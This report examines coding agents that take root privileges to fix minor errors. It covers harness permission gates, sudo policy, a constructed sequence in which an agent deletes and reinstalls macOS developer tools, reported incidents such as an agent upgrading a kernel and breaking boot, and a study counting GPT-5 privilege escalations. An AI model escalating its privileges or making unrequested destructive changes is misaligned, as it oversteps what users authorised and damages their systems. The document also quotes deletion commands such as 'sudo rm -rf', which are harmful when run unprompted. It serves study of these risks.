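# Coding agents that use sudo to fix minor errors, and the permission gates that can stop them

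## Coding agents, root and sudo

A coding agent is a language model that works on software in a loop, reading files, running commands and acting on the results. Developers use coding agents to write features, repair broken builds and set up machines, often on their own computers and in their own user accounts. Occasionally a command fails because the account lacks a permission or a developer tool has stopped working, and the agent tries to get around the failure by using administrator privileges. In the worst cases, it deletes system software that nobody asked it to touch and then reinstalls it.

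A coding agent's use of sudo to fix a minor error involves both the loop that turns the model's text into commands and the Unix rules on who may change which file.

### One turn of the loop

A language model produces only text. The program around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions and can also block them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it. OpenAI's counterpart is Codex CLI. Cursor, a code editor with its own agent, also has a harness.

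*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex CLI responds to a user's message. The harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of tools the model can request, the current folder and the user's message. One of the tools is the shell, which runs typed commands. The model replies with either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as printing a file. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model replies without a request. One user message can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

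The command gate is the check in the harness that allows a command, blocks it or refers it to a person before it runs. The gate may use patterns the user has written (allow, ask and deny rules) and the user's own small programs (hooks). A command that passes runs in the shell under the user's account. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the agent's reach in the terminal as "any command you could run", with examples that include package managers and system utilities. File permissions treat an agent's command the same as one the user typed, because both run as the same user.

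The result goes back to the model as text, whether it is a file listing, a compiler error, a "permission denied" or a refusal by the gate. According to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, Claude receives a rejection message in place of the output and typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. So a blocked command does not necessarily end the work, because the model may next propose a different command with the same goal.

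In Anthropic's worked example, a user asks Claude to fix the failing tests in one file. Claude runs the test suite and gets three failures, reads the source and the tests, edits the source, runs the tests again and sends a closing message. Anthropic counts this as four turns, three for the round trips of tool calls and results and one for the closing message. Bolin uses "turn" for everything from the user's message to the agent's final answer, but the shorter unit suits a discussion of single commands. None of the steps in the example needs more than the user's ordinary rights.

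A permission gate checks an agent's request but not everything that follows from it. For this reason, *Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of UT Austin course slides, separates what an agent can touch from when it must ask. Rules in the harness cover the tool call but not a script that the call starts. Only a sandbox, a set of limits enforced by the operating system, still restricts that script.

### Ownership, root and the sudo policy

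On Linux and macOS, every file has an owner and a set of permissions, and every program runs as a particular user. When a program tries to open or change a file, the kernel, the core of the operating system, checks whether the file's permissions allow that user to do so. Developers normally own their project folders. System directories such as `/usr` belong to root, the administrator account, which is exempt from ordinary file permissions. A build run from an ordinary account fails with a permission error if it tries to write to these directories. Apple's Command Line Tools, a package of compilers, git and related programs, are also in a directory owned by root.

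An ordinary user usually gains root's powers through `sudo`. The program's manual page, *sudo(8)* (Miller and other contributors, 2025), defines it as a command that lets a permitted user run another command as root or as some other user, subject to a security policy. In a tutorial on the programming site Baeldung, the user peter reads `/etc/shadow`, the protected file where Linux keeps its password records, by putting `sudo` in front of the command that prints the file and typing his password.

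The sudo policy is normally stored in `/etc/sudoers`, where the administrator specifies who may run which commands, as which user, and whether they must enter a password first. According to *sudoers(5)*, the manual page for that file, sudo by default asks users for their own password rather than root's, and doesn't ask root for one. On many personal machines, then, a user needs only their login password to run a command with administrator privileges. On macOS, only administrator accounts may use sudo by default, again with their own password, according to a post in the TidBITS forum thread *Can't remove Command Line Tools*.

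Sudo does not ask every time. After a correct password it writes a record, which Miller (2023), in *sudoers_timestamp(5)*, describes field by field: among other things it holds the user's identity, the terminal session and a time stamp. Sudo skips the prompt as long as

current time − time stamp < timeout.

The timeout is five minutes by default, and sudo restarts it each time it runs a command, so a session that calls sudo every four minutes can continue indefinitely after one password. The period varies between systems. It is 15 minutes in the manual that Debian ships and five in a published copy of Apple's *SUDOERS_TIMESTAMP(5)*. By default, sudo also keeps a separate authentication record for each terminal, so entering the password in one window does not unlock sudo in another. If there is no terminal, sudo ties the record to the parent process, which is the program that started sudo.

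An administrator can remove sudo's password prompt for a command by putting the tag `NOPASSWD` before it in the policy file. An example in *sudoers(5)* lets a user called ray stop processes, list files and remove print jobs as root without a password. If the policy has `ALL` in place of specific commands, the user may run any command. According to *sudo(8)*, there is no easy way to prevent such a user from opening a root shell. By default, sudo logs only the command that opened the shell, not the commands run inside it.

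Build servers commonly allow sudo without a password. According to GitHub's *Supported runners and hardware resources*, the Linux and macOS virtual machines that GitHub hosts for building and testing code both use passwordless sudo, so a job can install what it needs unattended. Development containers (isolated environments that share the host's kernel) often have the same setting or run every command as root by default. Most of these environments are disposable and can be rebuilt if ruined. On a laptop, passwordless sudo exposes the tools and files that someone uses for daily work.

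### Why an agent often cannot answer the password prompt

When a person types a sudo command in a terminal window, sudo reads the password from that terminal. An agent's shell often has no terminal, because the harness runs the command through pipes, which collect the output as text but aren't connected to a keyboard. Sudo then exits with the error "a terminal is required to read the password". A Cursor user pasted this message into the bug report *Regression: Agent terminals no longer support sudo or interactive input*, and recalled that in version 1.5 the terminal still paused for the password. The user who opened *Agent is unable to use sudo due to no TTY* (a TTY is a terminal) had already met the fault in 1.5. He wrote that before then he could type the password and sudo would remember it for a while.

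In practice, an agent can use sudo only if the policy requires no password, someone has recently authenticated to sudo in a session that the agent's shell shares, or the user types the password.

Whether the user can step in depends on the harness and its version. On 10 December 2025, vibe-qa (2025) reported on Cursor's forum that the agent in Cursor 2.2.8 on Linux could not run commands that need sudo. Dean Rie of Cursor replied the same day that the agent did not support sudo or root commands "right now", and advised running them by hand. The user objected that going through commands one by one was hardly "agentic" and cost time and money, and asked whether Cursor planned to add prompts for elevated privileges.

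That exchange covers only one product in one month. In *Sudo not working (again!) in terminal (Cursor version 2.3.40)*, which concerns a January 2026 build, staff replied that the user could open an interactive terminal from the command block and enter the password there. Staff repeated the advice in *Agent won´t accept sudo pass anymore* and explained that the model treats a password in the conversation as a leaked credential and refuses to handle it. The user replied that no prompt ever appeared.

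Support elsewhere is just as uneven. In *Cursor CLI shell interaction*, a user pointed to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, which detects the prompt and offers a key combination for entering the shell. According to a later reply, Cursor's command-line version had since added a similar feature. In *Regression: AI Agent Terminal No Longer Accessible*, on Google's developer forum, a user complains that his sudo commands hung or failed after an update because he could no longer reach the agent's terminal. A small harness whose source code is on docs.rs, a documentation site for the Rust language, redirects sudo's prompt so that the program can intercept it before it reaches the model.

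Users treat the missing terminal as a defect, and for their purposes it is one. It also keeps the agent from getting root access unless a person takes part, though this seems to be unintended. *Linux: sudo fails in manually opened integrated terminal* describes a different obstacle in an April 2026 build of Cursor. A process setting named "no new privileges" stopped sudo from becoming root, so entering a password would not have helped.

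### What counts as self-escalation

Self-escalation is when an agent, on its own initiative, uses or tries to use higher privileges than its task came with. Several events that look similar in a log don't meet this definition.

An agent that uses sudo may be doing what its user set it up to do. Burke's *claude-sudo* is a wrapper that adds a temporary rule to the sudo policy, logs the commands and launches Claude Code with passwordless sudo. He uses it to configure throwaway machines.

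An attacker may be steering the agent, for instance by planting instructions in a web page or file that the model reads. Security researchers call this prompt injection. An Anthropic warning, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison on his blog, lists data loss, system corruption and data theft as risks of letting Claude run arbitrary commands, and gives prompt injection as an example of how the theft might happen. Data loss and system corruption can also happen without an attacker.

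The user may also have started the agent as root. Every command then has full powers, and the agent doesn't exceed its permissions by using them. The damage can be just as great as with `sudo`, and a search of the command history for `sudo` might find nothing.

Having access to root does not make using it part of an agent's task. An agent on one of GitHub's build machines can call sudo at any time, even when its user has asked only for a spelling correction.

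When a user asks an agent to install a system package on Ubuntu, the usual method is `sudo apt-get install` followed by the package's name. GitHub gives that command in its instructions for adding the tool jq to a build machine. The request implies permission to use root, so the agent isn't escalating its own privileges by doing so. But the permission covers only that package. If the installer reports a conflict and the agent uses root to remove an unrelated program to resolve it, the agent has exceeded that permission.

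"Make the tests pass" is a harder case. The steps that Anthropic describes for such a request (run the tests, read the errors, find and edit the source, run the tests again) don't need root. But suppose the tests fail because the machine lacks a database library, and the agent installs it with sudo without telling the user. This is self-escalation even if the library is necessary and the user is pleased, because the task came with the user's ordinary rights and the agent chose to exceed them. If a goal gave permission for whatever serves it, hardly any use of root would count as self-escalation, since an agent can nearly always connect its command with the goal.

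An attempt to use root also counts if the gate blocks the command or sudo exits because it has no terminal, since the agent has made the same choice. An agent that tells its user the library needs administrator rights and asks how to proceed has not made an attempt. A command that triggers an approval prompt is an attempt, because the agent has already submitted it for execution. If the user approves, the use of root becomes authorised, although the agent still initiated it.

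### Changes that nobody requested

Self-escalation can be harmless. One of the examples in *sudo(8)* lists the files in a protected directory, which leaves the system unchanged. The user usually cares more about whether the agent has made an unrequested change, meaning a lasting change that the user did not ask for and the task did not need. Both conditions must hold, so the database library does not count if the tests depend on it, but replacing a working compiler would.

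An agent can make such a change without sudo, because an ordinary account already controls the documents in the home directory, access keys, the shell's settings, and often whole installations of programming languages with their packages. File permissions protect root's files from the user, but a program that runs as the user can change any file the user can.

An agent can make lasting changes to a user's setup without root. Installing Claude Code through npm, a package manager for JavaScript, can fail with a permission error when npm's global folder is somewhere the user cannot write, such as `/usr`. In 2025, Anthropic's *Common installation issues* gave a command that moves the program into the home directory and adds an alias to the shell's configuration, so that updates no longer need sudo. A user who follows those instructions has asked for the change. But an agent that meets a similar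 error during another job might rewrite the shell configuration when a folder inside the project would have been enough. Every terminal the user opened afterwards would start with settings he did not choose, even though the agent never had more than the user's own rights.

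## Deleting and reinstalling developer tools: the sequence and the reported cases

The Command Line Tools on a Mac illustrate how a small build error can lead to an unrequested change made as root. When they are too old for the installed version of macOS, Homebrew, a popular package manager, prints a sudo command that deletes them. We found no first-hand public report of a coding agent running that command on its own initiative, so the sequence below is a constructed example, although its error messages and commands are real.

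The closest report involves a person and a chatbot. In *Command Line Tools for Xcode 26.3*, a thread on the Mac Power Users forum, a user describes asking ChatGPT how to get rid of an update notice for the tools. ChatGPT suggested `sudo rm -rf /Library/Developer/CommandLineTools`. The user ran the command, restarted the Mac, found that the notice was gone and hoped that nothing else had broken. The user could read the command before running it, but a coding agent with passwordless sudo could delete the tools without anyone reading the command first.

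### What Homebrew prints when the tools are too old

When a developer asks an agent to install a package with Homebrew, Homebrew either downloads a prebuilt copy, called a bottle, or builds the package from source. Building needs the compiler in the Command Line Tools, so Homebrew first checks that their version meets the minimum for the Mac's version of macOS. In the copy of the code on Homebrew's *Module* page for these tools, the minimum is 14.0.0 on macOS 13 and 15.0.0 on macOS 14. A Mac with version 14.3 of the tools therefore passes on macOS 13 but fails after an upgrade to macOS 14, even though the tools haven't changed.

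The build stops with the message "Your Command Line Tools are too outdated." Below it is a recommendation to update them from Software Update in System Settings and, if no update appears there, to run two commands:

```
sudo rm -rf /Library/Developer/CommandLineTools
sudo xcode-select --install
```

The `rm` command deletes the directory and everything in it without prompting for confirmation. The `xcode-select` command then requests a fresh copy from Apple. The last option in the text is to download the tools manually from Apple's website. According to Homebrew's *Xcode and Command Line Tools Maintenance*, the file containing this text is the authoritative source for Homebrew's diagnostic messages about the tools.

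The error message narrows the choice of remedy for an agent that works only through the shell, though agents may also have other reasons for choosing drastic remedies. Such an agent cannot open System Settings, as a person could in a few seconds, and the only commands in the message are the deletion and the reinstallation. Older versions of Homebrew also printed a command for the update. *Fix 'Your CLT does not support macOS 11' error*, a developer's tutorial, reproduces one such message, with `softwareupdate --all --install --force` ahead of the deletion. An agent that sees the current message has to know of an update command from somewhere else.

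Homebrew also prints the deletion command when nothing is stopping the build. The *Module* page for its diagnostic checks lists those that are fatal to a source build, including the minimum-version check. A separate check for newer releases is not on that list. It prints "A newer Command Line Tools release is available", followed by the same instructions. An agent that treats this warning as the cause of an unrelated failure could delete a working compiler unnecessarily. Homebrew skips the warning on GitHub's build machines because it accepts that their system images will fall out of date, according to a comment in the code.

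Another check compares the software development kits on the Mac (the headers and libraries that programs build against) with the names of their folders. Homebrew added it after a faulty upgrade on macOS 10.14 mixed them up. If they don't match, Homebrew recommends a clean reinstall and gives the deletion command without first suggesting an update. If the kits belong to Xcode, Apple's full development application, the command deletes Xcode itself.

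Apple documents the same deletion, but for people who want to uninstall the tools. In *Xcode Command Line Tools update not wanted, but persists*, a 2026 thread on Apple's developer forum, an Apple engineer repeats the official steps, which are the same `rm` command and then `sudo pkgutil --forget com.apple.dt.commandlinetools`, which removes the receipt macOS keeps for an installed package. Homebrew leaves out the second step. Apple's *Command-line tools* index has separate articles on installing the tools and on choosing which version to use.

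Homebrew's user documentation is more cautious than its error text. The *Common Issues* page offers "non-destructive diagnostic steps" and asks readers to read the full error before changing any files or permissions. It also gives `xcode-select --install` without sudo, as do some of Homebrew's other error messages. The sudo before the reinstallation command therefore seems unnecessary, although the deletion does need it.

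### Remedies from least to most invasive

An agent that meets the "too outdated" error can do several things before it deletes anything.

| Remedy | Typical command | Needs root? | What it changes | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the installed version | `pkgutil --pkg-info=com.apple.pkg.CLTools_Executables` | No | Nothing | Nothing to undo |
| Check which developer directory is active | `xcode-select -p` | No | Nothing | Nothing to undo |
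| Install a bottle instead of building | `brew install` and the package's name | No | Homebrew's own folders | Uninstall the package |
| Select another developer directory | `sudo xcode-select -s` and a path | Yes | Which compiler and git later commands use | Select the old path again |
| Update the tools | `softwareupdate --install` and the update's label | Administrator authentication | Replaces the tools with a newer version | Download an older version from Apple and install it |
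| Delete and reinstall | The two commands that Homebrew prints | Yes, for the deletion | Removes every tool until a new copy arrives | Complete a fresh installation |
| Stop and ask | None | No | Nothing | Nothing to undo |

An agent can often tell whether there is a real obstacle by reading the version. The `pkgutil` command, which mac.install.guide's *Is Xcode Command Line Tools Installed?* recommends, prints the version from the package's receipt. Homebrew reads the same receipt for its minimum-version check, so an agent can compare the two numbers. Homebrew's newer-release warning uses the compiler's build number instead. According to a comment in Homebrew's code, different ways of installing the tools produce different version numbers, so a number that looks wrong does not prove that the tools are faulty.

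A Mac can have both the Command Line Tools and the full Xcode application, each with its own compiler. According to mac.install.guide's *Delete Command Line Tools on Mac*, `xcode-select -p` prints `/Library/Developer/CommandLineTools` if the standalone tools are active and a path inside Xcode if the application is. When an ordinary compile fails because the wrong set is active, switching to the other is a small fix that one command can reverse. Switching would not clear the Homebrew error in this example, because Homebrew reads the version of the Command Line Tools package in its fixed directory, whichever directory is active.

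Some installations need no compiler. According to Homebrew's documentation, users can install bottles and casks (packaged Mac applications) without developer tools. If a bottle exists for the package and the installed version of macOS, the agent can install it without changing the outdated tools.

Updating requires administrator rights, but an agent can limit the update to one package. In the Apple forum thread, the user ran `softwareupdate -l` without sudo, and the list had one entry, "Command Line Tools for Xcode 26.4-26.4.1", at 920,104 KiB (about 940 MB). According to the manual page, *softwareupdate*, the install option accepts either a named item or `--all`. The command in Homebrew's older message used `--all`, which selects every pending update. If a macOS update was also pending, an agent that ran this command could upgrade the operating system when it needed only the developer tools.

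Homebrew sometimes rejects the tools even though no update is available. The macOS 11 tutorial describes a case in which the update command found nothing newer. Running `xcode-select --install` may not help while the old copy is in place, because it may just report that the tools are already installed, as *Install and verify Apple command-line tools* explains. Deleting the tools first is the most invasive remedy, but many guides recommend it because it avoids this problem and works on some Macs when the other remedies don't.

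Under the previous section's definitions, an agent that deletes the tools without asking has escalated its own privileges in every case, because a request to install a Homebrew package doesn't grant root access. Whether it has also made an unrequested change depends on the Mac. If Software Update has nothing to offer and the package has to be built from source, the task may have needed the reinstallation, in which case the agent has made no unrequested change. If an update was waiting, or the message was only the newer-release warning, the deletion is an unrequested change. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what else would have worked on that machine, and an agent that skips the read-only checks doesn't know that.

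The macOS 11 tutorial mistakenly prints the author's command as `sudo rm -rf /Library/Developer/`, which deletes `CommandLineTools` along with its parent directory and anything else stored there. The author later says that deleting `/Library/Developer/CommandLineTools` is safe because it removes only the developer tools, which is reasonable advice for that narrower path. The wider deletion seems to have done him no harm, since the installation worked afterwards, but a model that repeats the command as printed would also delete the whole parent directory.

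Stopping to ask takes some of the developer's time, but the developer may know things the agent can't find by running commands on the Mac. For example, another project may depend on the current compiler, or the developer may be about to upgrade macOS. It makes sense to ask after the read-only checks and before the first command that needs administrator rights, because the agent can then report the installed version, the minimum required version and whether an update is available.

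### Between the deletion and the reinstallation

The deletion takes moments. The reinstallation takes minutes, if it starts at all.

Deleting the directory removes git, the clang compiler, the build program make and the headers that compilers need. If the standalone tools were the active set, `xcode-select -p` now fails with "unable to get active developer directory". mac.install.guide's *Xcode Command Line Tools* reproduces Homebrew's warnings that it can't find developer tools or git, which it needs for several internal functions. The package is still missing, and Homebrew, which was supposed to install it, now works less well.

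The deletion also limits what the agent can do. It can still read files and run basic shell commands, but it can't compile anything, and without another copy of git it can't compare its edits with the last commit or restore a file from the repository. The model receives each failure as a new error, so an agent that set out to fix an outdated compiler may start trying to restore git, which it deleted itself.

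On a Mac without the developer tools, `git --version` prints a note that they are missing and opens Apple's installer dialog, according to ComputingForGeeks' *Install Xcode Command Line Tools on macOS*. Other programs can trigger the dialog unexpectedly. In March 2026 two Mac users saw it for no obvious reason, and The Eclectic Light Company's *Who called git, and how Claude was caught red-handed* (2026) traced one of the two cases to Claude's desktop app, which had called git on a Mac without the tools. The system log for that launch contains two installation requests from two separate git processes. Nobody had deleted anything in that case, but it suggests what a user might see while an agent that has just removed the tools keeps calling git.

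`xcode-select --install` also opens a dialog. In the macOS 11 tutorial, the author clicks Install, accepts a licence agreement, waits a few minutes for the download and clicks Done. An agent confined to the shell can't complete these steps. The command exits once the dialog appears, so an agent that assumes the installation has finished will retry the build and fail. If it doesn't retry, it may wrongly tell the user that it has reinstalled the tools.

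The receipt can also mislead the agent. Homebrew's printed commands delete the files but leave the receipt, so `pkgutil` may still report a version after the tools are gone. Homebrew's code avoids this by checking that the compiler file exists before it reads the receipt. An agent should also check for the compiler, for instance by running it to get its version.

An agent with root access can delete the developer tools without anyone clicking anything. The ordinary way of reinstalling them doesn't require root, but someone has to click through a dialog. An agent with passwordless sudo on an unattended Mac can therefore delete the tools and then have to wait for a person before it can reinstall them this way. The wait is a few minutes if the developer is at the desk, but if the agent is working overnight or over a remote connection, nobody is there to see the dialog.

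An agent with administrator rights can avoid the dialog by installing the tools by label with `softwareupdate`, but only if Apple's update service offers the package to that Mac, which it doesn't always do. In the Apple thread, `softwareupdate -l` listed the tools as available after the user had deleted them, so an agent could have installed them this way. The tutorial *Xcode CLI Tools Won't Install* sends people to Apple's download page when the standard commands for removing and reinstalling the tools have failed. In the manual installation described in mac.install.guide's *Xcode Command Line Tools*, the user signs in with an Apple account, downloads about 800 MB, accepts the licence and enters a password to authorise the installer. An agent would need the user for most of these steps.

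Downloading the installer package before deleting anything would avoid most of the trouble, because the old tools would still be in place if the download failed. Homebrew's text lists the deletion first and the manual download last.

### Three reported cases

In each of the following cases, someone reports that an agent given a limited task made a drastic change to a system. None of the cases involves the Command Line Tools.

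The 2024 case comes from Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. Slashdot's *AI Agent Promotes Itself To Sysadmin, Trashes Boot Sequence* reprints Thomas Claburn's account of it from The Register. The second case is a December 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. The Financial Times first reported it, and Amazon published a rebuttal the day after the report. The third case is a user's claim in issue 59060 on the public tracker for OpenAI's Codex.

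| Case | Task | Reported action | Privileges | Result | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shlegeris's agent, 2024 | Open a connection to a desktop computer | Upgraded software and the Linux kernel, edited the boot loader's settings, rebooted | An account allowed to use sudo | The desktop no longer starts | Shlegeris, with a log, through Slashdot |
| Kiro at AWS, December 2025 | Resolve an issue | Deleted and recreated an environment | A cloud role with more permissions than expected | One service interrupted in one region | Unnamed employees, through the Financial Times; Amazon disputes the cause |
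| Codex issue 59060, 2026 | Reboot a server | Not clear from the title | Not clear from the title | Damage to systemd | One user |

Shlegeris had written the agent himself, as a Python program of a few hundred lines that ran Claude's commands on his laptop and returned the output. He asked it to connect to his Ubuntu desktop over SSH, the standard protocol for remote logins, but didn't give it the machine's address. The first attempt failed. The agent then searched the network with several tools, found the desktop and used his stored keys to log in without a password. He expected it to stop there, but it inspected the system, began a large software upgrade and investigated why the package manager was slow. The new kernel was not in use after the upgrade, so the agent edited the configuration of the boot loader, the program that starts the operating system. Shlegeris was watching and wrote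 that he was "amused enough to just let it continue".

The connection already worked, so the task needed none of the upgrades, which the agent used root to make without being asked. Two comments on Slashdot qualify that reading. One reader quotes the agent's instructions, which said it need not ask before installing software and should continue without the user's help where it could, and adds that the desktop's login message had offered 227 updates. Another reader objects to the headline because the agent had not hacked its way to higher privileges. That is correct, since the account could already use sudo, but it was still self-escalation.

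This is the best documented of the three cases because Shlegeris published a log. But it is two years old and involves a home-made harness, so it is weak evidence of how often current products behave this way.

According to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, decided to "delete and re-create the environment", which led to an AWS outage. PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI* quotes one of the newspaper's sources as saying that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention". The outage lasted 13 hours, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

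Amazon says the event briefly interrupted Cost Explorer, a service customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that it received no customer inquiries about the interruption. The company attributes the event to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls", and argues that any developer tool or manual action could have had the same result. In the Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, Amazon adds that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". It is unclear whether Kiro asked and somebody approved the deletion, or whether the engineer's settings let Kiro proceed without asking.

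Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* answers that a person could have made the same error, but this time an AI agent did. Both positions can be true, because excessive permissions explain why a deletion could succeed but not why an agent that was supposed to fix a problem would choose to delete the environment. That choice resembles the Command Line Tools example. According to Amazon, the role already had the privileges and the agent didn't raise its own, so the case is better evidence about drastic remedies than about self-escalation. Amazon concedes that the role was misconfigured, but the account of the deletion comes from unnamed employees. Amazon can see the logs, but it also sells Kiro, so it has a commercial interest in how the outage is explained.

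In issue 59060, a user claims that a request to reboot a server ended with damage to systemd, the program that starts and supervises services on most Linux systems. Rebooting a server normally requires root, so the request would permit the agent to use root for that purpose. Altering systemd would go well beyond that permission. But the issue's title is thin evidence, because it doesn't establish which commands the agent ran or whether the server was already faulty.

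The same caution applies to *Dangerous* (_j, 2025), a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. According to its title, gpt-5-codex "just attempted" to delete an entire file system with sudo, for no apparent reason. Even an attempt counts as self-escalation, but the title alone isn't enough to tell what the user had asked for.

People write such reports when something has gone wrong, and nobody counts the sessions in which nothing did, so the reports can show that an agent is capable of an action, but not how often it happens or which product is worst. For the same reason, the lack of reports of agents deleting the Command Line Tools is only weak evidence that they don't do it. If an agent deletes the tools and the build works after the developer clicks Install, the developer has little reason to post about it and may not know that it happened.

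Users can also blame the wrong program. One of the two Mac users who saw the unexpected git dialog suspected SilentKnight, a utility he had just updated. He asked Claude, which had him extract part of the system log and then agreed with him. The Eclectic Light Company found that the same extract pointed to Claude's own desktop app. Press summaries can make the same mistake. PC Gamer's summary attributes two AWS outages to Kiro, but in the Financial Times text, three employees link the earlier one to another Amazon tool, Amazon Q Developer.

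The reports also don't compare agents with people, who escalate too. In *Xcode Command Line Tools update not wanted, but persists*, the only problem was an unwanted line in System Settings. When the two documented sudo commands failed to remove it, the Apple engineer suggested several more, including deleting the update cache and killing the update process, and admitted that he had not wanted to try them on his own computers. The user ran most of them, but the cache deletion matched no files, macOS blocked the attempt to kill the process, and the line remained.

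## How often agents escalate when an error blocks them

Researchers can measure the rate of escalation, which incident reports can't provide, by giving an agent the same task and obstacle many times and counting what it does. Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) did this in *Agent Meltdowns*, using everyday errors such as missing files and denied permissions, without any attacker. Of 2,000 runs with an error, 1,297 (64.85%) contained unsafe behaviour of medium or high severity.

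That total covers thirteen kinds of behaviour, from searching unrelated folders to emailing strangers, so it is not a rate of sudo use. The most detailed results on privileges come from one model, GPT-5. When GPT-5 could not read a file and passwordless sudo was available, the researchers counted privilege escalation 22 times in 72 runs. They counted it 44 times in 72 runs when the task involved a file that required elevated privileges, and never when a Python script lacked a dependency. Each of these totals adds up the results from four harnesses.

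### The Cornell experiment

Jha and colleagues use the term "accidental meltdown" for unsafe or harmful behaviour that follows a harmless error, with no adversarial input. They ran each agent in a Docker container and created seven error scenarios by intercepting system calls, intercepting web requests or arranging files before the agent started. The four local errors were a missing file, a missing dependency, an unreadable file and a protected file. In the other three scenarios, a web page did not exist, arrived incomplete or came from a server that refused further requests. Each scenario also had a version with the same task and no error.

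The researchers ran GPT-5 in four harnesses: Codex, Claw Code, the HAL Generalist Agent and Magentic-One, a multi-agent system. Each harness had 18 runs per scenario (six repetitions of three phrasings), except the one with a non-existent web page, which had 120. They also ran smaller sets of runs with seven other models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, and a pilot with a fifth harness, Claude Code. They gave Codex, Claw Code and Claude Code full access to the file system, the tools and the shell, arguing that many people use these products that way. The results therefore apply to agents whose permission gate lets nearly everything through.

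Language models proposed categories of behaviour from the GPT-5 runs, and experts merged, split and rewrote the categories over three rounds. GPT-5.4 mini then labelled each run and recorded whether the agent had planned, attempted or completed the behaviour, how severe it was and whether the final answer mentioned it. In a check of 260 behaviours, experts agreed with the model on 96.5% of the labels and 89.2% of the severity ratings. On a sample of 150 runs with meltdowns, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed 82% of the time on whether a meltdown had occurred.

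A test for false alarms applied the same procedure to 406 successful runs. It found two behaviours of low severity, one of medium and none of high, a false-positive rate of about 0.25%. Evidently, the labelling model rarely mislabels ordinary work as a meltdown. But because these runs had no errors, the test can't show whether the model labels behaviour too severely after an error. A manual audit of 60 runs with medium- or high-severity labels is better evidence on that point, and it changed none of the categories.

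The overall percentage also depends on the mix of scenarios. Unsafe behaviour appeared in 91.7% of the runs in which a server refused further requests and 89.4% of those with a protected file, but in only 10.6% of those with a missing dependency. The non-existent web page accounts for 840 of the 1,920 runs outside the pilot (a calculated figure), so its rate of 69.5% has a large effect on the overall percentage.

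### Privilege escalation at an unreadable file

In the unreadable-file scenario, the user asks for something small, such as a one-line version of a file for a team meeting. The account can't read the file but can use sudo without a password. In the protected-file scenario, the user asks for one value from a file in a protected folder. The table shows how often the researchers counted privilege escalation in each scenario. The model was GPT-5, and each cell covers 18 runs.

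| Harness | Unreadable file, passwordless sudo | Protected file | Missing Python dependency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claw Code | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Codex | 6 | 11 | 0 |
| HAL Generalist Agent | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| Magentic-One | 14 | 16 | 0 |
| All four (arithmetic) | 22 of 72 | 44 of 72 | 0 of 72 |

GPT-5 escalated in most of its Magentic-One runs with the unreadable file, but only once each in Claw Code and HAL. The model was the same, so the difference must come mainly from the harness, the program around the model. With the protected file, there were more escalations in every harness and the gap narrowed.

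Eighteen runs are too few to estimate a rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval calculated from Codex's 6 in 18 is about 16% to 56%. The table supports the contrast between Magentic-One and Claw Code on the unreadable file, but the difference between Codex and Claw Code on the protected file, 11 versus 10, is too small to rank them.

The researchers define privilege escalation more broadly than self-escalation, counting plans to use higher privileges and checks on whether sudo is available as well as actual use. Escalation can therefore involve very little use of sudo, as in one published run. GPT-5.4, working in Magentic-One, had to report a value from a file that only root could read. After the system refused access, the agent searched the surrounding folders, read a log of earlier sudo commands and used sudo to list its own privileges. It learned that it could run any command as root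 without a password. It then printed the shell's environment variables, which happened to contain both the value and the researchers' OpenAI key, and gave the user the value.

Jha and colleagues write that the agent used its new privilege to print the environment. In the published log, however, the agent runs that command without sudo and uses sudo only to list its privileges. A run like this still fits their label, so the 22 and 44 are upper limits on how often GPT-5 ran something as root in these scenarios.

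When a user names a restricted file and asks for its contents, an agent that uses root to read it is still self-escalating, though mildly. The request could be taken as permission to use any means the account allows, but the user may not have known that the file was restricted.

### The zero for missing dependencies

The missing dependency is the only scenario in which GPT-5 never escalated, and it is also the closest to a tooling error such as outdated Command Line Tools. If the 72 runs were independent, zero escalations would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 4% (calculated from the number of runs). For a single harness with 18 runs, the limit is about 15%.

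The agent had little reason to use root in this task. The user asked it to run a script and report whether a certain step had completed, and one phrasing of the request asked for "output or errors". The agent could do everything the user wanted by reporting that the script had failed. The researchers also say the dependency does not exist, in which case no installation could have fixed the script. An agent asked to install a package or repair a build has more reason to use root, because reporting an error leaves that task unfinished.

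Another problem is that none of the thirteen label categories covers unrequested installations or removals. If an agent had installed several packages or removed one that conflicted with the script, the labelling model would have had no obvious category for it. Even the privilege category is an awkward fit for installing a library with sudo, because it concerns using higher privileges to reach a protected resource.

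The labelling model had a catch-all label for other risky behaviour, with an instruction to use it only in very rare cases, and never used it in the final evaluation. The earlier search for categories also looked for unsafe changes to the file system, so someone would probably have noticed an agent deleting a compiler. An unnecessary installation could more easily have passed as ordinary troubleshooting.

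Agents kept working after they hit the error. Even in runs without a meltdown, Codex took on average about ten times as many steps as in the version without the error (arithmetic). The labelling model rated none of those steps as unsafe, but they may have included changes to the container that the categories don't describe. The lack of unsafe ratings is reasonable evidence that GPT-5 doesn't try to access protected resources when a Python import fails, but much weaker evidence that it doesn't make unrequested changes.

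### What else happened at the permission barrier

Unsafe advice was the most common label with the unreadable file, appearing 42 times in 72 runs (calculated), nearly twice as often as escalation. It means the agent suggested that the user loosen the file's permissions, rerun the agent as root or weaken another security control. The label appeared 22 times with the protected file. In Claw Code, GPT-5 gave unsafe advice 12 times and escalated once with the unreadable file. With the protected file, it gave unsafe advice 6 times and escalated 10 times.

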